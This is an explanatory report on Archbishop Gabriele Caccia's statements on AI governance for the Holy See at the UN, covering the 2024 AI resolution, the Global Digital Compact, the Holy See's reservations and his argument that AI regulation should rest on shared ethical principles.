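# Archbishop Gabriele Caccia on global AI governance and the Global Digital Compact

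## Who Caccia is and how the Holy See speaks at the United Nations

Gabriele Giordano Caccia is an Italian archbishop and a career diplomat of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. He headed its mission to the United Nations in New York as Permanent Observer from January 2020 to March 2026. In those years governments at the UN agreed their first common texts on artificial intelligence (AI): a General Assembly resolution in March 2024 and, six months later, the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. They also created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it. Caccia spoke about these efforts several times, always for the Holy See and often in words written by popes or Vatican departments. Two of the Holy See's best-known requests came from other people. Pope Francis asked for a binding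 treaty on AI, and Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher told the General Assembly in 2023 that the Holy See supported an international organisation for AI.

Caccia, a native of Milan, trained at the Pontifical Ecclesiastical Academy, the Vatican's school for diplomats, and began as an attaché in Tanzania, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV names Archbishop Caccia papal ambassador to United States* (2026). After years in the Secretariat of State in Rome, he became apostolic nuncio, or papal ambassador, to Lebanon in 2009 and to the Philippines in 2017. Pope Francis named him to the UN post in November 2019, and he started the following January. Pope Leo XIV appointed him nuncio to the United States on 7 March 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026), but he continued to deliver statements in New York until 25 March. His successor, the Lebanese archbishop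 Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, was not appointed until 25 July, according to the Holy See Mission's *Appointment of the Permanent Observer of the Holy See*. Other diplomats spoke for the Holy See at the first meeting with the scientific panel's co-chairs and at the first Global Dialogue, which both took place between those dates.

### What an observer state may do

The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer State at the UN since 6 April 1964. For forty years it took part in the General Assembly by invitation. UN News' *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN* notes that the Holy See made its views known through press releases during that time. The Assembly made the Holy See's rights permanent in resolution 58/314 of 1 July 2004, which the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* (2004) reproduces in full.

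Under that resolution, the Holy See may take part in the Assembly's annual general debate and speak on any agenda item in a plenary meeting, after the last member state on the list. It has a right of reply and may circulate its own papers as official Assembly documents without asking a member state to submit them. It may also raise points of order on proceedings that involve it, but it cannot challenge the presiding officer's ruling. It cannot vote in the Assembly or put forward candidates.

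Under the resolution, the Holy See may co-sponsor only drafts that refer to the Holy See. A note by the Secretary-General, issued six weeks later (United Nations, 2004), adds that it may never be the sole sponsor. The Assembly acts on a draft the Holy See co-sponsors only if a member state requests it. The Holy See can therefore comment on a general resolution about AI and talk to the governments drafting it, but it cannot co-sponsor the resolution unless the draft mentions the Holy See.

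The 2004 list contains no right to make reservations, but the Holy See makes them in its spoken statements. On 23 September 2024, the day after governments adopted the Pact for the Future (to which the Global Digital Compact is an annex), a Holy See representative took note of the adoption and then set out how the Holy See understands certain terms in the text (Holy See Mission, 2024). A reservation of this kind records a disagreement without changing the agreed wording.

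The Holy See has more rights at conferences open to "all States", the UN's phrase for meetings that admit members of the UN and of its specialised agencies. It belongs to at least one such agency, and at these conferences it can vote, sponsor texts and submit candidates on the same terms as a UN member state. It can also join treaties in its own right, and is a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Holy See is interested in a binding AI treaty, and if governments negotiated one at an all-States conference, it would have a vote on the text, which it does not have on General Assembly resolutions.

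### Whose views a Permanent Observer states

The Missouri Catholic Conference's *Lebanese Archbishop El-Kassis to Serve as Holy See's Permanent Observer to UN* (2026) describes permanent observers as roughly equivalent to ambassadors. An ambassador delivers the position of the government that sent him, in this case the Holy See. Christian's *Holy See warns global nuclear disarmament, AI regulation 'imperative' at UN* (2025) explains that the Holy See represents both Vatican City State and the supreme authority of the Catholic Church, including the pope. Its observer speaks for a body with settled teaching, and he mostly argues by citing that teaching.

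Caccia's speech *AI* (2024), given on 21 February at an event his mission hosted at UN headquarters, is a good example. He named five texts or addresses by Pope Francis and, between those references, surveyed secular rule-making, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to the UN's own negotiations then under way. Papal wording may also appear without quotation marks. Caccia asked his audience to make human dignity "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies", words Francis had used in March 2023 in an address to the Minerva Dialogues, a Vatican gathering of technologists and church figures.

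Caccia's own contribution lies in what he selected, what he stressed and how he applied it to current UN business. In *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (2025), delivered on 7 May to a UN forum on science and technology, he drew on three paragraphs of a long Vatican document and connected them to the planned panel and dialogue. The document was written mainly for teachers, parents and clergy, and Caccia turned its argument into advice for governments designing institutions. The mission publishes its statements without naming a drafter, so his staff or Rome may have influenced the choice of passages.

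### The pope, Parolin, Gallagher, Balestrero and Caccia

Two popes held office during Caccia's time at the UN. Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. Caccia made his two AI statements of that spring on 6 and 7 May, when the Church had no pope. In both, he relied on documents from Vatican bodies and did not quote a pope by name.

Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, is the pope's chief minister and outranks every other diplomat here. He came to New York in September 2024 and spoke at the Summit of the Future, where governments adopted the Pact. A newsletter from the Holy See Mission (2024) makes clear that the reservations of 23 September are his. Five days later he addressed the general debate. The text that the Holy See Mission (2024) published does not name the speaker at the top, but the speaker quotes the earlier address with the words "As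 I said during the Summit of the Future".

Gallagher is Secretary for Relations with States and International Organizations, in effect the foreign minister. He endorsed an international AI organisation in the general debate of 26 September 2023, which UN News covered in *A 'club of elites' will not realise the multilateral future we need*. Two years later he spoke on AI at the Security Council, mainly about weapons. The text is in Independent Catholic News' *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI* (2025).

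The Holy See also has a Permanent Observer in Geneva, who is easy to confuse with Caccia because they share a title. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero has held the Geneva post since June 2023 and also covers the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis appoints new permanent observer to the UN in Geneva* (2023). Because the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva, Balestrero gave the Holy See's statement there on 7 July 2026 (de Carvalho, *Holy See*, 2026).

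A single text can carry three of these names. In July 2025 Pope Leo sent a message to the AI for Good summit, a UN technology meeting in Geneva. The message was Leo's, but Parolin signed it on his behalf and Balestrero read it aloud (Vatican City State, 2025). The three men divided the work in the same way a year later, according to Vatican City State's *The Need for Dialogue in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026). Vatican City State, the small territory around St Peter's, can also cause confusion because it sometimes speaks under its own name. The president of its civil administration did so on 9 July 2026 at another UN technology forum in Geneva, and Vatican City State (2026) published his statement separately from anything the Holy See's diplomats said that week.

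In New York, the more common problem is that a statement doesn't name its speaker. The text of 6 May 2025 on the mission's website names no one, but the mission's monthly newsletter names Caccia as the speaker (Holy See Mission, 2025). According to the June 2026 newsletter, Msgr. Marco Formica, a counsellor at the mission, delivered the statement to the scientific panel's co-chairs on 19 June (Holy See Mission, 2026).

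### The Church texts he relies on

*Laudato Si'* (2015), Pope Francis's encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on the care of the environment, argues that technical power has grown faster than human responsibility. Caccia cited it in February 2024 as a call for caution about technology. The Holy See Mission has also used it elsewhere, for instance in its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024).

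The Rome Call for AI Ethics (February 2020) is a statement of principles from the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian ministry signed it with the Academy. The statement is voluntary, but it includes a call for "new forms of regulation", particularly for facial recognition, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pontifical Academy for Life, tech companies call for ethical use of AI*.

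Francis's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, treats AI as a social and political question as well as a technical one. In it, he asks for a binding treaty.

*Antiqua et Nova* is a note on artificial and human intelligence by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. They dated it 14 January 2025 and released it two weeks later. Caccia's statement of 7 May 2025 is based on it.

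*Magnifica Humanitas* is Pope Leo's first encyclical, on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital in the industrial age, and released it on 25 May, though some reports give 15 May as the publication date. In its summary, the Holy See Mission (2026) stresses Leo's warning that technology can concentrate power. Caccia had left the UN by then, so he never cited the encyclical there, but he did cite it in Washington on 3 June 2026, at a gala for the AI industry and policymakers (Decode39, *The Algorithm and Humanism*).

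These texts differ in authority. An encyclical is the pope's own teaching, while *Antiqua et Nova* comes from his departments. The Rome Call is an agreement with companies and public bodies, which do not have to share the Church's beliefs. It has the least doctrinal authority of the three, but it may be the most useful to a diplomat addressing governments of every religion and none.

### Dignity, the common good and the technocratic paradigm

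Human dignity, in Catholic teaching, is the worth that every person has simply by being human. It doesn't depend on ability or usefulness, and nobody can lose it. Caccia uses it as a test for technology, which he said in February 2024 is ethically sound to the extent that it helps people respect that dignity and express it more fully. Francis's peace message adds that the test should come before anyone uses the technology. Governments can easily accept a principle this general, but it settles little by itself. Two of them could both affirm human dignity and still disagree about police use of facial recognition.

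The Church has a religious reason for this belief, that God created human beings in his image, and Holy See speakers often say so. Parolin spoke of "God-given dignity" at the Summit of the Future, and Balestrero did the same in Geneva. Caccia did not give this reason in his AI speeches of February 2024 and May 2025. Three short speeches are limited evidence, but the omission fits his setting. The UN Charter already affirms the dignity and worth of the human person, so delegations can accept an appeal in those terms without accepting a theology. Archbishop Celestino Migliore, who held the New York post more than a decade before Caccia, used the same vocabulary. Migliore (2004), in *Explanation of the Status of The Holy See at the United Nations*, named human dignity and the common good as aims that the Holy See and the UN share.

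The common good means the social conditions that allow all people and groups to flourish. It differs from the sum of individual benefits, since a technology could raise average welfare and still leave some groups out. Caccia concludes from this idea that AI policy should treat innovation as part of a larger project and judge it by what it contributes to that project, and that the benefits of AI should reach everyone, not only "the privileged few".

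The technocratic paradigm is the Church's name for the belief that every problem is "solvable through technological means alone". Francis developed the idea in *Laudato Si'*, and Caccia quoted *Antiqua et Nova* on it in a May 2025 speech. In the same speech he called AI potentially "an extraordinary tool for humanity", but he objected to using it as the standard answer. He argued that a society that turns to AI by default may lose the habits of mutual help and debate that people would otherwise use to deal with problems together. Evidence could support or undermine this claim about social effects, but he offered none in the speech.

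The main statements on AI and digital policy outside the military field are these:

| Date | Forum | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2023 | General Assembly, general debate, New York | Archbishop Gallagher |
| 21 February 2024 | Holy See side event on AI, UN headquarters, New York | Archbishop Caccia |
| 23 September 2024 | Summit of the Future, New York | Cardinal Parolin |
| 28 September 2024 | General Assembly, general debate, New York | Cardinal Parolin |
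| 6 May 2025 | Economic and Social Council, special meeting on AI, New York | Archbishop Caccia |
| 7 May 2025 | Forum on science, technology and innovation, New York | Archbishop Caccia |
| 3 June 2026 | AI Honors gala, Washington | Archbishop Caccia, as nuncio |
| 19 June 2026 | Dialogue with the scientific panel's co-chairs, New York | Msgr. Formica |
| 7 July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Archbishop Balestrero |
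| 12 October 2026 | General Assembly, Second Committee, item on information technology, New York | Holy See delegation |

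## The 2024 AI resolution, the Global Digital Compact and the Holy See's reservations

On 21 February 2024, a month before the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, the Holy See's mission hosted a lunchtime event on the subject at UN headquarters. It partnered with Net One and New Humanity, two associations that grew out of the Focolare, a Catholic lay movement. Caccia spoke as host. The panellists were Father Philip Larrey, a philosopher at Boston College, and Laura Gherlone, who studies semiotics at Argentina's national research council. According to the mission, they discussed questions ranging from the meaning of consciousness to how AI can amplify bias.

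Caccia listed six efforts to set rules or principles for AI:

- UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence
- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies
- the G20's principles
- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima process
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the British safety summit of November 2023
- the European Union's AI Act

Only the AI Act, which the EU had yet to adopt formally, would create legal duties. Turning to the UN, he said that President Biden had called in the heads of the large AI companies the previous summer and that the United States had "followed up" in New York with a draft of the General Assembly's first AI resolution. He also mentioned the interim report of the Secretary-General's expert advisory body on AI, and said that "in these very days we are working on a Global Digital Compact". The "we" may mean his delegation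 or everyone at the UN. He neither endorsed nor criticised the draft resolution or the Compact.

He also asked, but did not settle, what digital technologies will do to individual lives and to societies in the longer term, and whether AI can "truly exhibit qualities that are uniquely human". Governments did not take up the last question in the resolution or the Compact. In answer, he offered the test of human dignity, but this is a matter of degree, and he did not say at what point a technology fails it. He asked for "effective regulations" when summarising Pope Francis's peace message of the previous month, but left out the message's request for a binding treaty.

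### Resolution 78/265

The Assembly adopted the American draft as resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024, as the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024) confirms. Some pages, including IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, give the date as 11 March. That date is printed on the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024).

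The resolution covers AI outside the military field, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. Much of it concerns international development. The Assembly resolved to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and called on governments to help poorer states with infrastructure, training and money. It encouraged all governments to write their own rules for AI and to promote many measures, including testing systems for risks before release, letting users and outsiders report faults, labelling AI-generated content where feasible, and offering people some redress when an automated decision harms them. It also encouraged research into how AI affects jobs.

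The firmest wording is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This gives governments a standard for ruling out systems, which Caccia's dignity test does not, although they would still have to agree on which systems fail it.

The resolution does not bind any government, because under the UN Charter the Assembly can generally only make recommendations to member states, apart from matters such as the UN's own budget. It also uses soft verbs ("encourages", "invites", "calls upon") and often adds "where appropriate" or a reference to national priorities. A state that ignored paragraph 5 might well break a human rights treaty it had joined, but the resolution itself creates no new legal duty.

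The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, after its president asked whether members wished to adopt it and nobody objected. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) incorrectly describes a "unanimous vote". It lists China and 122 other countries as co-sponsors. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, said her government had consulted more than 120 countries on the draft. She said the resolution built on earlier work, including four of the six efforts on Caccia's list, so the list he gave in February was probably typical among diplomats in New York.

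The Holy See said nothing about the resolution at that meeting. Caccia spoke immediately before the AI item, as the last speaker in a session marking the International Day for the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. He discussed prejudice, education and the treatment of migrants. He did not mention AI, although the Secretary-General had urged technology firms to address racial bias in AI in his message that morning. Little can be inferred from this silence, since only Thomas-Greenfield spoke on the AI text. Mexico's delegate later asked to explain her government's position, but the president refused because he had already closed the item.

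The Holy See did not sponsor the draft either, and could not have, because the draft does not refer to it. In the resolution, the Assembly asked states to bring a "disability, gender and racial equality perspective" into policy. The Holy See regularly objects to the term "gender", but the record of the meeting contains no reservation on it.

### How governments negotiated the Compact

The Compact took longer to negotiate and caused more trouble. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the talks, which began with consultations in February 2024 and continued through a series of drafts that changed the AI objective. In the first revision, which the United Nations issued as *Global Digital Compact* (2024) on 15 May, governments were to "strengthen" the international governance of emerging technologies, including AI. The second, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 26 June,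 put AI before emerging technologies and replaced "strengthen" with "enhance". By 11 July, the objective in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) mentioned only AI, and the final text kept that wording.

The co-facilitators put the July draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. Agreement proved difficult, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, close observers feared until the last moment that governments would not adopt the compact.

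The last dispute took place in public on 22 September, at the opening of the Summit of the Future. The UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) records Russia's complaint that delegations had never negotiated the Pact together, paragraph by paragraph. Mexico's delegate replied that there had been many rounds of negotiations. Russia, with Belarus and Nicaragua, proposed an amendment on non-interference in states' internal affairs. The Republic of the Congo, for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, with the Compact as its first annex, without a vote.

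Caccia's own part in these negotiations is hard to establish. The best evidence is the *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) by Digital Watch, a service that follows digital policy. It lists the Holy See among the delegations that wanted universal internet connectivity, better digital skills, help for people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups, and reliable information online. Only the Holy See asked for a separate section on protecting children. The summary does not name the speaker, but the consultation took place eight days after Caccia's speech, so he or one of his staff may have delivered the remarks.

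The same summary lists no Holy See position under AI, but it includes the Holy See in a long list of delegations that wanted to build on existing institutions, avoid duplication or improve coordination. This does not necessarily conflict with Archbishop Gallagher's support, five months earlier, for an international AI organisation. Digital Watch grouped several positions in one entry, and a delegation could oppose duplication while still believing that AI needed its own body.

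No written Holy See submission to the 2023 and 2024 Compact talks appears to be public, nor does any statement from the talks under Caccia's name. The February newsletter from his mission covers the side event but does not mention the consultations. He may have done a good deal in private meetings, as diplomats often do, but nothing published so far justifies crediting him with any part of the Compact's text.

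The request about children had a mixed result. The adopted Compact has no separate section on them, but under its objective on a safe digital space, governments promised to set national policies on children's online safety by 2030 and to monitor how platforms deal with sexual exploitation. Other delegations also cared about children's safety, so these passages are weak evidence of Holy See influence.

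### What the Compact says about AI

The last of the five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* covers AI. In it, governments agreed on a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" and gave the UN "an important role" in governing AI. In February, China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, had asked for the UN to have a leading role. Russia had disputed the need for supranational regulators.

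Governments then promised, in general terms, to study where AI is heading, make their rules compatible, help developing countries build and govern AI, and promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". The most concrete results are two new UN bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, whose terms were left for later negotiation. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to fund AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries.

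Elsewhere in the Compact, governments promised to develop open AI models that benefit society and called on technology companies to identify AI-generated material by labels, watermarks and similar means. The Compact's definition of a technology's life cycle follows the March resolution, naming the same eleven stages in the same order. Both texts exclude military uses.

The Compact does not ban any kind of AI or create a regulator. It also has little legal weight. At the Summit, the Russian delegate called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that". Two weeks later, in the debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), the American delegate said his government understood that the Pact and its annexes create no rights or obligations under international law. Governments will review progress at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that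 begins in September 2027.

### Parolin's address and the two reservations

Cardinal Parolin addressed the Summit on 23 September and discussed AI third, after poverty and disarmament. He said there was "an urgent need to regulate" technology, and in the text published by the Holy See (2024) he asked for "a regulatory framework for AI ethics" covering AI's whole life cycle. He said the framework should address data protection, accountability, bias and the effect of AI on employment, among other things.

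Governments had touched on all these subjects in the Compact. Parolin went further in one respect by asking for regulation, while they had promised mainly to study AI, share practices and make their separate rules compatible. He did not say who should write the framework or whether it should bind states, and he did not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue.

He then made his two reservations. The first concerns the terms "sexual and reproductive health" and "reproductive rights". The Holy See applies them to the health of the whole person, mind and body, including maturity in sexuality and in the married love of a man and a woman. It does not accept that they cover abortion, access to abortion, or drugs that cause it. In the second, Parolin said the Holy See understands "gender" as grounded in "the biological sexual identity that is male or female".

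Parolin addressed both reservations to the whole package, but only the one on "gender" applies to wording in the Compact. The terms "sexual and reproductive health" and "reproductive rights" appear in the Pact itself, not in the Compact. Governments promised universal access to both under Action 8 of the Pact, as quoted in *Summit of the Future*, a report by the women's health advocacy group ARROW. In the Compact, governments promised to close the gender digital divide, bring a gender perspective into their plans for internet access, and counter gender-based violence committed through technology. The word "gender" does not appear in the objective on AI, which is the Compact's main passage on AI governance, so the Holy See has no reservation about any wording there.

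The Holy See's wording on gender goes back to the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, and it did not write these reservations with digital policy in mind. The Holy See (2024) repeated the wording at a UN population commission earlier in 2024, noting that the reservation "remains valid and in force". The Holy See Mission's newsletter says that Parolin "restated" the reservations. The Pact's promise on reproductive health also refers back to the Cairo programme, so the two sides were continuing a thirty-year-old argument.

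The Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes as a single resolution, without taking a position on each paragraph, but a delegation could still support the AI passages and object to others. A government that disliked one phrase could try to block the whole package, dissociate itself from it, or let it through and put its disagreement on record. The Holy See has no vote, so it could not vote against the package. The Assembly had decided beforehand that delegations should explain their positions on the Pact in their national speeches, which is why Parolin's reservations appear in the middle of an address about poverty, peace and AI.

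Member states made similar statements. Austria's delegate said on 7 October that his country had joined the consensus even though the migration paragraph in the Pact's other annex, the Declaration on Future Generations, conflicted with its position. He added that the Pact's wording on disarmament was not "agreed language" for future negotiations. Such statements are useful because diplomats like to copy phrases from earlier texts on the ground that everyone has already accepted them. If a delegation later cites the Pact to show general agreement on what "gender" means, the Holy See can point to Parolin's speech.

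### Later statements in Geneva and New York

A month after the Summit, Archbishop Balestrero was much warmer about the Compact than Parolin had been about the Pact. Balestrero (2024), in *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to WSIS outcomes*, told a UN commission on science and technology in Geneva that the Compact's adoption was "a significant milestone in fostering international cooperation". He did not repeat the reservations. The tone probably differed because Parolin was responding to a package that included the language on reproductive rights, while Balestrero was speaking only about the digital annex.

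Balestrero wanted the commission to build on the Compact by helping to write guidelines for the ethical development of AI and giving countries a place to share good practice. He thought this could lead to an ethical framework that would support an international instrument on AI. He also asked for help with computing capacity in developing countries, and for affordable internet access that reaches rural areas. The following April, in *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (Balestrero, 2025), he complained of a "significant lack of progress" towards the affordable universal connectivity that governments had promised in the Compact.

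The UN returned to these subjects in New York on 16 and 17 December 2025, when governments reviewed the twenty years since the World Summit on the Information Society, a two-part UN meeting in Geneva and Tunis that set the first shared goals for the internet. Caccia was still Permanent Observer, but the Holy See (2025) published its statement without naming the speaker, so it can be attributed only to the delegation. The delegation called ethical reflection and safeguards "essential" in AI and quoted Pope Leo's concern about what the technology may do to people's "capacity for wonder and contemplation".

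The delegation welcomed the section of the review's outcome document on human rights and ethics, especially its support for regulation that protects users, above all children. The Holy See had raised this concern on its own in February 2024. The delegation also asked for investment and international cooperation to bring digital technology to developing countries. The statement contains no reservations. It does not mention the Compact, although governments had asked in the Compact for this review to work out how the older summit's forums could help carry it out.

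## Caccia's case for shared ethical principles as the basis of AI regulation

Caccia gave his fullest account of why AI needs regulation in two short statements, on 6 and 7 May 2025. The 6 May text, Holy See (2025), has the same heading and guiding question as a session in ECOSOC's *Special meeting of the Economic and Social Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the programme for an afternoon meeting of the UN's main body for economic and development policy. The programme's question differs only in covering "inclusivity" as well as ethics. Each delegation had two and a half minutes, which helps to explain why the argument is so compressed. He gave the second statement at the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation.

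### The argument, step by step

Caccia never set out his reasoning as a single argument. Put together, the two statements give this one:

1. AI brings large benefits and large risks.
2. If people rely on AI as the standard way to solve problems, they may lose habits of solidarity and debate.
3. If basic services run only on AI, they may favour people with money.
4. The international community therefore has a responsibility to regulate AI.
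5. Regulation has to rest on ethical principles that the parties share.
6. The Rome Call shows that governments, companies and religious bodies can agree on some.

On 6 May Caccia said only that AI "poses many risks". The next day he described two, both arising from exclusive reliance on AI "without appropriate checks and balances". His criticism would therefore largely not apply to a school or clinic that used AI alongside its staff.

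Caccia argued that people with money already have advanced, personalised AI tools, while others struggle to get access to technology at all. When a service moves entirely to AI, he said, the better-off adapt and the rest fall further behind, even if nobody intended it. He gave health care as an example, using the phrase "medicine for the rich" from *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI.

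The argument that AI's risks justify regulation would persuade most delegations, but it doesn't establish who should regulate. Caccia assigned the responsibility to "the international community". ECOSOC's *Summary by the President of the Economic and Social Council* (2025) instead recommends rules "at the national level", although several speakers at the meeting wanted harmonised international standards, which is closer to Caccia's position.

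Caccia gave the least support to the claim that regulation must start from common principles. He called this "essential" but did not say why. Governments license medicines and inspect aircraft without first agreeing on an ethical theory, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for the rest of the world. The best case for his view is probably practical. Companies sell the same AI systems in many countries and for many purposes, so regulators who start from different principles may write conflicting rules. Some speakers at the ECOSOC meeting worried about this. That makes shared principles useful to regulators, but Caccia claimed they were essential.

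It is also unclear who would share these principles. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the same meeting that 118 countries remain largely outside the global discussions on governing AI.

Caccia cited the Rome Call, the Vatican-sponsored statement of 2020, as evidence that agreement is possible. On 6 May he listed six of its principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability and privacy. The next day he named four, replacing "responsibility" with "accountability". He did not define any of them on either day. Besides Microsoft and IBM, the signatories include the chipmaker Qualcomm, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. Light of Truth's *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome call for AI ethics* reports that Welby signed for the Church of England when he was archbishop of Canterbury.

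But the Rome Call's signatories chose to sign, so their agreement is weak evidence about those that did not. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI would have supported his case better, because it applies to all 194 of UNESCO's member states. Caccia had listed it among international efforts in February 2024, and other speakers at the ECOSOC meeting praised it. He may have preferred the Rome Call because companies had signed it too, and the session was about how governments and the private sector can work together.

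People can also agree on the names of principles while disagreeing about what they mean. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They found that the guidelines converged on five principles, including transparency and responsibility, but that the drafters differed widely over what the principles meant and how to put them into practice.

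Caccia closed the 6 May statement with a phrase from the Pact for the Future, in which governments agreed to promote the "responsible and ethical use" of science and technology. He cited the Pact even though seven months earlier Cardinal Parolin had recorded the Holy See's reservations about other terms in the same package.

### What he had already said in 2023

Part of this argument goes back to 31 August 2023, when Caccia addressed a UN forum on promoting a "culture of peace" in the digital era. The mission's text, Holy See (2023), does not name the speaker, but Merlo (2023), in *Holy See at UN*, identifies him. Caccia discussed digital technology in general and its effects on education and public debate. He mentioned AI only as the theme Pope Francis had chosen for his next peace message.

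Caccia had already warned that too much dependence on digital tools could turn education into a commodity and reduce it to passing on technical knowledge, when young people also need parents, teachers and communities to form their character. In 2025 he made the same complaint about society as a whole. He also said in 2023 that technology can help bring about a better world if it comes with "an ethic inspired by a vision of the common good".

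In 2023, the duties Caccia described were mainly those of people who use technology. He said that freedom of expression carries duties, and he quoted Francis on the need to respect facts. He did not call for regulation or mention the Rome Call or the gap between rich and poor. By May 2025 he had turned to the responsibilities of governments. In the meantime, governments had adopted the 2024 AI resolution and the Global Digital Compact, so a diplomat had far more UN business on AI to comment on.

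### Speaking to an American audience

As nuncio, Caccia has spoken about AI to audiences that include the people who build it. On 3 June 2026 he opened the AI Honors gala, a dinner in Washington for more than 400 guests from government, business and universities. According to Decode39, he said that the future of AI "cannot be guided by one field alone" and that it needs "science and policy, business and public service, ethics and faith". He also drew on *Rerum Novarum* to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution.

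Caccia's claim that no single field can guide AI continues a theme from the UN, where he had praised the Rome Call for bringing different kinds of institutions together. Few people would dispute the claim in general terms, but he did not say who should decide when the fields disagree, for instance when engineers consider a product ready and ethicists do not. He did give religion a place among the fields that should guide AI, which he had not asked for in May 2025.

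He was also more openly religious in other ways than he had been at the UN, where he had kept to arguments that a secular delegation could accept. *Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, an article in Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, describes a prayer based on the prophet Micah in which Caccia asked that nothing the guests built should ever "diminish the grandeur of the human person".

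On 9 September, Caccia joined a panel on the encyclical at Georgetown University, a Catholic university in Washington, and called for a "moral voice" on AI. He explained that "not everything which is possible to be done should be done" (Catholic World Report, *Apostolic nuncio calls for 'moral voice' in AI development*, 2026). He also asked who is accountable when a machine decides on life and death, though Acosta (2026), in *IA*, reports that this question was about war.

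Catholic Standard's *At Georgetown University dialogue, future of artificial intelligence* reports that he also discussed civilian AI that day, relaying the pope's account of algorithms that block people's access to health care and jobs because the data behind them contain prejudice. This adds to his May 2025 argument that people lost out because they could not afford good technology, since cheaper access would not help people whom the technology misjudges.

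He also repeated Leo's demand that AI "be disarmed", a pointed remark in the country where several of the leading AI companies are based. In the encyclical, Leo applies the word to economic competition as well as weapons, and objects to a race for larger datasets and stronger algorithms in pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance.

In all these speeches, Caccia appeals to dignity and the common good and argues that ethics should shape AI from the start of its development. The biggest change is in what he asks of his listeners. At the UN he told governments that they had a responsibility to regulate. At the gala, by Decode39's account, he concentrated on the purposes that should guide the technology, and at Georgetown he presented the encyclical as a set of questions "that we have to tackle together". The settings probably explain much of this change, since a blessing before dinner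 doesn't suit legislative proposals and an ambassador has reason to be careful about telling his host country what laws to pass. His sources changed too, but that has little to do with America, since Leo had published a new encyclical and any papal diplomat would have cited it.

### An illustration: first consultations by AI

Caccia has not discussed the following example. Suppose a public health service requires every patient with a new health problem to consult an AI system first. The system asks about symptoms, then offers advice, books a doctor's appointment or sends the patient to hospital.

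Transparency would require the service to tell patients they are dealing with a machine and to publish how often it makes mistakes. A doctor who takes over a case would need to see what the patient reported and why the system gave its advice.

Inclusion would mean patients who have no smartphone, see poorly or speak a minority language get a consultation as good as anyone else's. The service would probably have to keep some staff on the telephone or at a desk. It would also have to check whether the system misses illness more often in some groups than in others, the danger Caccia relayed at Georgetown.

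Accountability would require a particular person or body to answer for the outcome when the system sends home someone who is seriously ill. The service would need to keep records that an investigator could follow, and patients would need a human to complain to.

These requirements rule out some bad schemes, such as an app with no alternative and no published results. They still leave a regulator with most of the difficult decisions:

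- how many missed illnesses to tolerate, and whether to compare the system with a doctor today or with a doctor in three weeks' time
- whether to approve the most accurate system if doctors cannot follow its reasoning
- how much data on ethnicity, income and disability to collect, since tests for bias need such data and privacy is a reason not to hold it
- whether patients may refuse the AI without losing their place in the queue
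- whether the health service, the software company or the supervising doctor pays when something goes wrong

Some of the choices are hidden in the design. Speaking for the delegation in June 2026, Msgr. Formica said that every system embodies choices in what it "measures, ignores, and optimises" (Holy See, 2026). If engineers tune the system to shorten queues, it will send more people home than if they tune it to catch rare diseases. A regulator who looked only at how the service used the system could miss that choice.

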